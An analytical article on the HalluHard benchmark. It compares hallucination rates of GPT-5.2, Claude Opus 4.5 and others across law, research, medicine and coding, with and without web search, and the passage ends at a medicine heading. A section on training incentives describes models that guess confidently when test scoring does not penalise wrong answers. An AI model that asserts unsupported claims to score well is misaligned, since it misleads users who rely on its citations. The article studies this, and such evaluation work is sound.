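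### How the settings affected the ranking

The launch ranking shows each model at what the HalluHard team took to be its default effort, so it doesn't show each model's best performance. The team lists medium as the default for GPT-5.2-thinking, but OpenAI says the default is none. A programmer who left GPT-5.2's setting unchanged would therefore have been using the fourth-place configuration, which is only 1.2 points ahead of Opus 4.5 without search. The team also didn't test GPT-5.2's "xhigh" level, which was above high.

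Developers can also adjust how random a model's output is, through a setting called temperature. At 0, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, and higher values make its choices more varied. The team set the temperature to 0 for most models. It couldn't change the setting for OpenAI's models, and it left Gemini at 1.0 because Google advises against lowering it.

This inconsistency seems harmless. At a temperature of 1, Opus 4.5 without search averaged 59.6% instead of 60.0%. GLM-4.7-thinking averaged 77.1% at 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Neither model would have changed places in the ranking.

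The ranking uses GPT-5.2-thinking's usual medium effort setting, so it leaves out a high-effort result on legal questions. At high effort and without search, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 25.7% on these questions, the lowest in law for any configuration in the paper. With search, Opus 4.5 had a rate of 33.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking at medium effort had 35.6%. Using the high-effort figure for law would lower GPT-5.2-thinking's average from 53.8% to 51.8%, which is still third place.

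It's less clear whether high effort would also have changed first place, because the team didn't test it with search on. If high effort had lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate with search by 7.8 points in every domain, as it did in law without search, the model's average would have been 30.4%, almost tied with Opus 4.5 at 30.2%.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most in law, where raising the reasoning effort from none to medium cut its hallucination rate by 12.9 points. The same change cut the rate by less than 5 points in research and coding, and raised it slightly in medicine. With more effort, GPT-5.2-thinking would probably have come closer to Opus 4.5 without overtaking it.

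## How much did web search lower the rates, and why did errors remain?

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60.0% to 30.2%, and reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's by a little under a third, from 53.8% to 38.2%. The effect varied so much between domains that these averages are a poor guide to it. In the table, rates are percentages and changes are percentage points.

| Domain | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | Change | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Change |
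|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | −11.8 | 33.5 | 35.6 | +2.1 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | −54.4 | 75.3 | 52.6 | −22.7 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | −56.4 | 74.0 | 48.8 | −25.2 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | +3.3 | 32.2 | 15.8 | −16.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | −29.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | −15.6 |

Web search helped both models most in research and medicine, where at least 74% of their claims had failed without it. Opus 4.5 improved by about 55 points in each domain, and GPT-5.2-thinking by about 24.

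In law, search made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate. The rate rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, since GLM-4.7's rate in law varied by 4.8 points over three runs. GPT-5.2-thinking still had room to improve, because its rate was 25.7% at high reasoning effort without search. Search lowered Opus 4.5's rate in law, but only to about the level of GPT-5.2-thinking without search.

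In coding, by contrast, search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate to 15.8%, the lowest coding rate of any configuration at launch. The rate fell by 11 to 19 percentage points in each of the four programming languages. In Python, where turning on reasoning had made the model worse, search cut the rate from 30.0% to 11.3%.

Opus 4.5 produced about 20 more faulty coding answers with search than without, out of 600. Thirteen of these were in Elixir, and its error rate in R didn't change. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in five, so there is no good evidence that search harmed Opus 4.5's code. But search's failure to help is surprising, because online documentation lists package names and function arguments.

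With web search on, Opus 4.5 ranked first overall, 8 points ahead of the runner-up, GPT-5.2-thinking. Its lead came mostly from research and medicine, where it was 23.0 and 19.6 points ahead. It was 2.6 points ahead in law but 13.2 behind in coding, where it gave nearly twice as many faulty answers as GPT-5.2-thinking.

### Having search is not the same as using it

Fan and colleagues ran search at each provider's default settings, which let the model decide when to search. They don't report how often either model searched. If Opus 4.5 rarely searched while writing code, that would explain why search made so little difference there.

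Later models differ widely in how often they search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

The researchers then reran the prompts for which each model had searched, this time with search off. On a five-point factuality scale, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without, so searching seems to have made its answers slightly less accurate. In HalluHard, by contrast, the Claude model gained more from search than the GPT model.

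The two results are compatible because Sonnet 4.6 searched for most of the everyday prompts, including many it could presumably have answered from memory, whereas HalluHard requires precise citations that few models can remember. The factuality scores are also too rough for a difference of 0.12 to mean much, since the automated graders came within one point of human graders only 67% to 77% of the time on the study's quality measures.

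### Invented sources gave way to misdescribed ones

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report problems with the cited source (reference failures) separately from problems with the content (content-grounding failures). With search, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

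With web search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell by 82% and its content failures by 65%. In percentage points, content failures fell more, by 54.4 points compared with 31.6 for reference failures. The Decoder wrote that content errors fell much less than reference errors, which is true only of the proportional drop.

Because a failed reference also fails the content, the content figure combines claims with a bad reference and claims that misdescribe a real source. Subtracting the reference failures leaves only the second group:

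| Out of every 100 research claims | Reference fails | Real source, but claim not supported | Neither failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.3 | 16.1 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 45.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 45.2 | 48.4 |

This calculation assumes that every reference failure also counts as a content failure. The judge's printed instructions for law require this, and Fan and colleagues describe the research instructions as similar. A second calculation avoids the assumption by subtracting reference failures from the overall hallucination rate, which counts each failed claim once. The result is almost the same, with a fall from 45.4 to 22.6 for Opus 4.5 and from 47.2 to 46.2 for GPT-5.2-thinking.

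Search therefore halved the share of claims for which Opus 4.5 cited a real source that didn't support the claim. Search also made GPT-5.2-thinking's claims more accurate, but the same share hardly moved because more of its claims now had a real source: about 94 of every 100, compared with about 72 without search. Among claims with a real source, its failure rate, meaning the share that the source didn't support, fell from about 64% to 48%. Had it stayed at 64%, search would have raised the number of these failures from 46 to about 60 per 100 claims. Opus 4.5's failure rate on the same basis fell from about 74% to 24%.

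The models also made different claims with search than without it. A model that has just found a paper may write something more specific about it than a model working from memory, and specific claims are easier to get wrong. The comparison measures how reliable each configuration's own claims were, so it may understate how much search helped with any particular fact.

The errors that remained with search are harder for a reader to catch because more of them involve a real source. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of content failures involving a real source was about 62% without search and about 88% with it. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss these errors.

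Fan and colleagues say that content failures are far more common than reference failures in every configuration and domain. This is partly because the judge's rule means the content rate can hardly be lower than the reference rate. After subtracting reference failures from content failures, Opus 4.5 without search misdescribed real sources only slightly more often than it cited bad ones (45.3% against 38.6%). Their statement clearly holds with search on, when misdescribed sources outnumbered bad references by about three to one for Opus 4.5 and seven to one for GPT-5.2-thinking.

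HalluHard reports invented and misdescribed sources separately only for research questions. The same breakdown would be especially useful for law, where GPT-5.2-thinking's total hallucination rate did not change with search. Search might have had no effect, or it might have removed invented cases while adding misdescribed ones.

### Other tests also find working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC, 2026) tested both of these models as "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. The study used 130 research queries. Software extracted every citation and fetched the linked page, and a language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

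The links worked 98.7% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 98.3% for GPT-5.2, and more than 92% of the pages were on topic for both models. But the cited page supported the claim in only 76.8% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. About 23% and 41% of claims were therefore unsupported, compared with 24% and 48% of the HalluHard research claims that cited a real source.

The two results probably match more closely than their methods justify. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model fails if the citation supports only the last one. Opus 4.5 also produced a usable report for only 90% of queries, while GPT-5.2 did so for all of them. Still, two teams using different questions and judges found that GPT-5.2 misdescribed its sources about twice as often as Opus 4.5, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of HalluHard's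 judge. It could come from the models or their search tools.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found reference errors in models with web search. Eight such models made up 4.8% of the web addresses they cited, and two deep research agents made up 10.7%. One of the agents, from OpenAI, made up only 3.5%, possibly because it could cite only pages it had visited, though outsiders can't confirm this.

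Amani and colleagues found a lower rate of 1% to 2% for ordinary chatbots. HalluHard's rates of 6% to 7% are roughly similar, though they also include real sources cited with a wrong detail.

### PDFs and the choice of sources

Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the content failures that remained. One is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A model could cite a paper correctly from its title and abstract, but it would have to guess or remember the methods and detailed results. HalluHard's judge can open PDFs, so it would check those guesses against text that the model had never read.

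*Retrieved but Not Read* showed with its sports questions that reading the page matters. But if neither GPT-5.2-thinking nor Opus 4.5 could open PDFs, PDFs alone can't explain why GPT-5.2-thinking misdescribed real sources twice as often as Opus 4.5.

The medical results are a partial check on whether PDFs caused errors, because the HalluHard team wrote the medical questions from guidelines it had downloaded as PDFs. With search on, each model's rate in medicine was within 4 points of its rate in research. The rates could be this close because PDFs caused trouble in both domains, or because they caused little trouble in either.

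Fan and colleagues also think the difference in content failures between the models likely comes from the sources they used. Claude cited significantly more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Together with the PDF problem, this plausibly means that GPT-5.2-thinking tended to select documents it couldn't open, while Opus 4.5 tended to select web pages it could. Encyclopedia articles also state general facts in plain language, which makes it easier to support a general claim with one.

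Source choice could explain the whole gap, though, only if the two models cited very different mixes of sources. Suppose, for illustration, that both models misdescribe encyclopedic pages 10% of the time and papers 60% of the time, and cite nothing else. To produce failure rates of 24% and 48%, Opus 4.5 would need to cite encyclopedic pages for 72% of its claims, and GPT-5.2-thinking for only 24%. The launch paper doesn't give the actual shares. If they were closer together than this, some of the gap would have to come from how carefully each model used the sources it found.

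The preference may also come more from the search engine than from the model. Amani and colleagues examined search results from conversations donated by 613 chatbot users. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources in ChatGPT's results but never appeared in Claude's. Each model then chooses which results to cite. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages its searches returned, and Claude about 20%.

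If source choice is the main reason for Opus 4.5's lead, the lead is less impressive than it looks. One of HalluHard's research questions, for example, is how survival analysis handles censored observations, cases where the event of interest hasn't happened by the end of the study. A statistician might prefer an answer that cites the original papers, even if it were somewhat less reliable, but citing a better source doesn't raise a model's score on HalluHard.

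The launch paper doesn't test either explanation. To test the PDF explanation, the team could rerun the research questions after giving the models a tool that converts PDFs to text. If the explanation is right, GPT-5.2-thinking's 48% failure rate should drop sharply. To test source choice, the team could compare the models' failure rates within a single type of source. Source choice would explain the gap if both models failed equally often when citing papers, but not if GPT-5.2-thinking still failed twice as often.

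### The right fact with the wrong citation

Some of the failures may be attribution mistakes. A model might take a fact from one search result and cite another, which HalluHard would count as a content failure. Fan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility in connection with search.

Amani and colleagues looked for this directly by splitting chatbot answers into individual claims and comparing each one with the pages the model had cited, then with the pages its search had returned but it hadn't cited. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by the uncited pages. Human annotators agreed with the automated verdicts on support 93% of the time. These figures can't be converted into a share of HalluHard's failures because the range is wide and they include sentences without any citation, which HalluHard ignores.

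Some failures appear less serious than others. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported only by a page that was retrieved but not cited scored 3.33 out of 5 for factuality, almost the same as claims supported by a cited page (3.35 to 3.47). Claims that no retrieved page supported scored 2.84. A lawyer would object to both kinds of failure, since a brief needs the right authority, but someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true has more reason to worry about claims with no support in any retrieved page.

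HalluHard could separate the two if its software saved every page a model retrieved and the judge checked each failed claim against all of those pages.

### More searching can make things worse

Fan and colleagues are fairly optimistic that more computation and stronger web checking will reduce errors in detailed, cited claims, provided that models retrieve and read the documents faithfully. They think niche facts are a harder problem because new ones keep appearing.

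Reading the pages seems to be the important part of that advice, because retrieving more of them doesn't reliably help. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two newer models could make before writing a report. GPT-5.4's citations supported its claims 78.6% of the time with a limit of two calls, 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9% over the same range. The links stayed on topic throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one.

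The steepest part of GPT-5.4's decline, from two calls to ten, is also the least certain, because a report made with only two calls may contain few citations. Just 14 citations, 11 of them correct, would give the 78.6% score. Between ten calls and 100, the score fell by a smaller 8.7 points.

Retrieving too many pages could have contributed to the gap between GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 in HalluHard. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt and Claude's about 17. If GPT-5.2-thinking also retrieved more pages than Opus 4.5 in HalluHard, it had more material to mix up. Counting the pages each model retrieved would be an easy first check.

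### Should the score without search count at all?

In July 2026, Florian Brand argued that only HalluHard's results with search matter. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the benchmark's creators, replied that searching for every statement would cost too much, so models still rely on memory.

Brand has the better case for the kind of question HalluHard asks. The score without search measures a use that a careful professional would avoid when looking for a medical guideline or a legal precedent with citations. Without search, about 28% to 39% of the two models' research claims had a bad reference, so neither was fit for the job.

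Andriushchenko's point about cost depends on what a search includes. When HalluHard's judge checked the claims in ten answers, the Google results cost about $0.11, or roughly a cent per answer. Running the model that read those results cost more. Time is also a problem, since few people would wait for a chatbot to check every fact as slowly as SAFE does.

Chatbots answer most messages without searching. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, Claude searched in about 3% of exchanges and ChatGPT in about 6%. But many messages, such as a request to rewrite an email, don't call for facts, and the share of replies that involve a search has been rising on all four platforms they studied.

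Brand's rule would also have left only two configurations to compare at launch.

Even with web search, a model's score partly depends on what it remembers from training. When Amani and colleagues checked answers that a model had written after searching, at least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the search had returned. The researchers think those claims probably came from the model's training.

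## How did the rates differ across law, research and medicine?

Models that answered from memory hallucinated far less often in law than in research or medicine. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 44.8% of its legal claims, 84.0% of its research claims and 85.6% of its medical claims. For each leading proprietary model, the gap between law and the other two subjects was larger than the gaps between the models.

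The table gives the flagship models' hallucination rates in percent. The coding column shows the share of whole answers with an error, so it isn't comparable with the others.

| Configuration | Law | Research | Medicine | Average of these three | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 15.8 |
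| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 66.2 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 71.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 72.7 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 77.5 | 74.6 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 86.2 | 61.8 |

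Fan and colleagues tested 15 model configurations without search. Hallucination rates ranged from 33.5% to 77.3% in law, from 75.3% to 96.9% in research, and from 72.7% to 95.7% in medicine. The highest rate in law, GPT-5-nano's, was only 2 points above the lowest rate in research. Every configuration's rate was higher in research than in law, by 20 to 42 points. Rates in research and medicine were within 4 points of each other for every configuration except GPT-5.2 without reasoning, whose rate was 6.7 points lower in medicine. In coding, between 25.7% and 74.6% of answers contained an error.

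### The order changes with the subject

With search, Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2-thinking by much more when coding is left out. Its average hallucination rate across the three citation-based domains is 30.6%, compared with 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking. This 15.1-point gap shrinks to 8.0 points in the headline ranking because of GPT-5.2-thinking's excellent coding score. The three-domain average is a better measure of how reliable a model's citations are, since it excludes coding and doesn't mix scores for claims with scores for whole answers.

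The top nine configurations rank in the same order when coding is excluded. Further down, both DeepSeek configurations move ahead of GPT-5 without reasoning, which has an average hallucination rate of 78.9% across law, research and medicine. DeepSeek's coding results therefore account for much of its low overall rank.

In law, even with search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated about as often (33.0%) as GPT-5.2-thinking did without it (33.5%). Four other configurations without search had higher rates, between 44.8% and 46.9%: Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-thinking. GLM-4.7's rate in law varied by more than this 2.1-point range between runs, so the order of these four means little.

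Without search, Opus 4.5 ranked first in coding, second in law, third in research and fourth in medicine, where GPT-5-thinking was slightly ahead of it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off had the lowest hallucination rate in medicine without search, only 1.3 points below its rate with reasoning on.

### Where the questions came from

The three question sets have different origins, which matters for interpreting the gap. Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial legal research tools on 202 questions. Fan and colleagues chose four types of question because they invite open-ended answers: Supreme Court holdings, legal rules, changes in the law, and bar exam questions. A language model then wrote 50 more questions in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student reviewed them.

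Since 50 of the 250 questions were generated, about 200 should have come from the earlier study. But at most 150 of that study's 202 questions belong to categories that HalluHard lists. The HalluHard team may have taken more questions from the larger collections that Magesh and colleagues used for some of theirs.

The two missing categories are probably hard for a model without search. One has questions that rest on a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by blocking the sunlight from someone's solar panels. The other has questions about basic facts of particular cases, such as who wrote the opinion in a 1994 patent dispute in Massachusetts. Leaving these out may have made HalluHard's legal set easier than the original, though the team excluded them because of the form of their answers.

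Fan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the research questions from the abstracts of papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post their work. They used only papers that had appeared by 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Half the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

To create the medical questions, the team downloaded guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England's health service. They converted the guidelines to text and had GPT-5-mini write questions like those in a written exam. One example is a request to discuss protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, including their mechanism, typical targets and clinical use, "according to authoritative guidelines".

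### Why law might be easier

Most of the gap between domains seems to come from what the models can recall without documents, and the best evidence for this is the results with search on. With search, Opus 4.5's rates in the three domains were within 4 points of each other, and law was the worst. GPT-5.2-thinking still did better in law than in research, but the gap shrank from 42 points to 17. If research and medical claims were harder to state correctly, or if the judge were much harsher on them, Opus 4.5 should have kept a large gap too.

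Two simpler explanations don't hold up well: that the research papers and guidelines were too recent, and that the legal rules are more lenient. Every published knowledge cutoff for the models is in May 2024 or later, after the source documents came out, though a document can still be missing from the training data. The legal rules are, if anything, stricter, since a legal citation can fail on its volume, page, court or year.

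Any further explanation is conjecture, but the most likely one is that legal rules and holdings are repeated in more texts than research findings are. Later court opinions, lawyers and students all restate the holdings of leading cases. A model asked whether a witness may repeat the mechanic's remark about visiting his mother can cite the hearsay exception for statements of intent in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which any evidence textbook covers. The detailed findings of a scientific paper may appear in full only in that paper.

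Fan and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why models misdescribe real sources more often than they invent them. Paper titles appear all over the web, while the papers' detailed content appears mainly in the full text. The argument also fits the gap between domains, though they don't apply it there.

The research questions aren't necessarily obscure. The team's published example is about how survival analysis handles censored observations, a subject with its own textbooks. A model could answer it from famous papers and still attribute to one of them a detail it doesn't contain. The medical example is similarly broad. So the difficulty may come less from the topic than from having to say what a particular document contains.

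Guidelines are also revised over time, so a model might accurately remember a recommendation from 2021 and fail because the judge opened a later version. The launch paper does not indicate how often this happened.

The HalluHard team could test the repetition explanation with data it already has. If repetition matters, questions written from papers with more than 1,000 citations should produce much lower rates than questions from papers with fewer than 30. A small difference would suggest that the models struggle with the contents of papers in general. The launch paper gives only one rate for both halves together.

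### Errors increase over a conversation

Hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third in all three citation-based domains. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. They counted the wrong references that reappeared in later answers, but only in the research domain and only for seven configurations without search.

| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated (%) |
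|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7 |

The shares vary more than the counts. GPT-5.2's share is high partly because it made few wrong references. The counts are also small compared with the number of claims the judge checks, which is up to 1,000 across the second and third answers of 100 conversations. If each of GPT-5.2's 34 repeated references supported one of those claims, they would account for about 3 percentage points of its rate in those turns, and Opus 4.5's ten would account for 1 point. Some of those claims would presumably have failed anyway with a different bad reference. The count would also miss any false belief that a model carried over without repeating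 the citation.

A different kind of experiment better supports the idea that earlier errors lead to later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and Fan and colleagues cite it as the same phenomenon.

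Because Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors, their experiment shows cause and effect, which a count of repeated references can't do. Larger models also got worse as the researchers added errors, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a history free of errors.

However, reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, they stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most of the configurations in HalluHard reason before they answer, so on this evidence self-conditioning should hardly affect them. HalluHard's own counts are mixed, since reasoning lowered the share of repeated references for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but raised it for GPT-5.

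Keeping a running total is also a poor stand-in for a research conversation. A model can add a number using only the latest total, but answering a follow-up question about a paper it has just cited requires going back to what it wrote about that paper. Reasoning could therefore protect a model when it keeps a running total but not when it answers follow-up questions.

The explanation also doesn't fit coding well. Models' faulty code stays in the context in later turns, just as their bad citations do, yet their coding error rates fell. The narrowing of the task outweighed any harm from the earlier mistakes.

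*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) found a similar decline in medicine with real questions. Five models were asked, in order, the questions that patients had put to verified physicians in conversations on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. GPT-4o, one of the five, graded all the answers against the physicians'. By the third turn, wrong answers were about three times as common as in the first. Depending on the model, a wrong answer in one turn made a wrong answer in the next 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely.

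A difficult case would produce the same pattern, so that last figure is weaker evidence for compounding errors than it looks. If a patient has a rare condition, a model may well get every question about it wrong, whether or not its earlier wrong answers are in its context. Compounding errors also don't explain the differences between models well. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 began with the best scores, 75.2 and 72.3 out of 100, and fell the furthest, by 16.2 and 25.0 points. Weaker models made more mistakes at the start, so they had more of their own errors to build on, but their scores levelled off or rose slightly, although they also had less far to fall.

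The patients in that study wrote their follow-ups in reply to a physician, so a question might make little sense after a model's quite different answer. This may also have contributed to the decline. HalluHard avoids the problem because each follow-up responds to what the tested model wrote.

*ThReadMed-QA* also describes a control that would suit HalluHard. The researchers replace the model's earlier answers with the physicians' and then ask the same follow-up question. If scores still fall over the conversation, the model's own mistakes can't be the reason. HalluHard could replace the first answer with one whose citations had all passed. Deleting the earlier answers would take less work. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, cites work in which removing all of a model's previous replies sometimes did not harm the conversation.

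Research agents, which work through many steps without a user, show something similar. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced later errors back to the earlier ones they seemed to follow from. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the original errors occurred in the first third of the work, compared with the third expected if they were spread evenly. But an early error has more steps left in which to lead to others, so some of this excess would appear even if early errors were no more harmful than late ones.

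### Obscure facts are harder than invented ones

Fan and colleagues also used their 350 short questions about obscure and invented things to test whether a fact's subject or its obscurity matters more. The questions covered art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, the team wrote two sets of 50 questions each. One set covered real but little-known things, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other covered artworks and papers the team had made up. Both sets used the same templates, so only the item differed.

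One question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, a work that doesn't exist. The remaining 150 questions are about invented or extremely obscure facts in geography, history and science. One of these is about the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, which the team invented.

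Models were more likely to hallucinate about real but obscure items than about invented ones, where they more often said that they didn't know. The researchers saw this in both art and research, with no clear effect of subject area. Bang and colleagues had observed much the same in HalluLens, where models were fairly good at recognising that something didn't exist.

The team hypothesizes that obscure titles appear rarely in the training data, while invented ones don't appear at all. The model would then have seen enough of an obscure title to treat it as real but not enough to answer correctly, so it would do worse on obscure titles than on invented ones, at least for citations.

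The experiment provides suggestive but not conclusive evidence about the gap between law and the other domains. Its five subjects didn't include law or medicine, and only art and research had separate sets of obscure and invented items. The questions required short facts such as a year, a journal or a DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), rather than a page of claims about a document's contents. If subject makes no difference, the large gap in the main results would have to come from how well known the required facts are, as the repetition explanation predicts.

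In coding, models generally made the fewest errors in Python, by far the most widely used of the four languages tested. DeepSeek-Chat had errors in 48.7% of its Python answers, compared with 80.0% in Scala and 82.7% in Elixir. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be further evidence that models hallucinate more about niche knowledge.

### Why a model guesses

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why models often don't indicate that their recall of a paper is incomplete. One concerns the first stage of training, and the other concerns how developers test models.

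In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The researchers prove that this produces errors even if the training text contains none. Their argument starts from the fact that a model assigns a probability to every possible statement. Anyone could therefore use it as a crude detector of valid statements, by accepting those whose probability is above some threshold. They show that

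error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate of the detector) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ is small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is small as well. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. A detector can't separate true dates from false ones unless it has seen them, and the model must then give false dates a good deal of probability.

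In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It would rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times. The page range of a little-cited paper probably appears rarely, as a birthday does, so the model is more likely to get it wrong than a capital.

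Later training can remove many of these errors, so the result doesn't predict the hallucination rates of finished products like those in HalluHard. The second reason is that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always at least as good. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

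Developers pick and tune models by their scores, so tests that don't penalise wrong answers favour models that guess. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors, getting over three quarters of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered twice and kept its answer only if the two matched. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

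Fan and colleagues use this argument to explain their results on obscure items, where a guess has some chance of being right. It explains less about their results on invented items. A guess about an artwork that doesn't exist can't be right, but plain accuracy scoring doesn't penalize it, so the incentive alone gives a model no reason to abstain. The models must also have some ability to detect that an item is unfamiliar, which is the other half of the team's hypothesis.

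HalluHard's scoring discourages guessing only weakly when hallucination rates are high, because an extra claim raises a model's expected rate only if it is more likely to fail than the model's average claim. A model with a 30% rate does best to leave out any claim that is less than 70% likely to pass. At 85%, which is typical of research and medicine without search, a model would lower its expected rate by adding any claim with a better than 15% chance of passing.

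### Other evidence from law

Magesh and colleagues tested three products for lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve documents from legal databases before answering. The companies had advertised this as a way to avoid hallucinations, in one case promising "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers read the answers themselves and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of them. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two.

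HalluHard's 33.0% for Opus 4.5 with search is a share of claims, while Westlaw's figure, which looks the same, is a share of answers. The share of Opus 4.5's answers with at least one failure was probably much higher than 33.0%, so the older legal tools probably did better by that measure.

Incomplete answers have the opposite effect, lowering the legal study's hallucination rates relative to HalluHard's. The legal study included refusals and correct answers without citations in the total, while HalluHard leaves out abstentions. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and more than 40% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Excluding incomplete answers, the rate was about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately.

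The studies also define hallucination differently. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if a cited source doesn't support one of its key statements. They found Lexis+ AI applying the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. HalluHard checks each claim against the source it cites, so an accurate description of *Casey* with a correct citation would pass, even though a lawyer who relied on it would lose the argument. But HalluHard fails a claim for one wrong page number, which probably wouldn't count as a hallucination in the legal study, which focuses on key statements.

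An earlier study cited by Magesh and colleagues found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. HalluHard's highest rates in law without search overlap with that range, and its lowest are well below it. The models are newer, but the questions also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

HalluHard adds follow-up questions, which are rare in legal testing. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of multi-step legal agents, describes earlier legal hallucination benchmarks as confined to single answers. LexAgentHallu also separates misstated elements of a rule, omitted exceptions and wrong legal effects, all of which HalluHard would record as content failures. These finer categories would be more useful to someone deciding which parts of a model's legal answer to check first.

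### Bad citations and good advice in medicine

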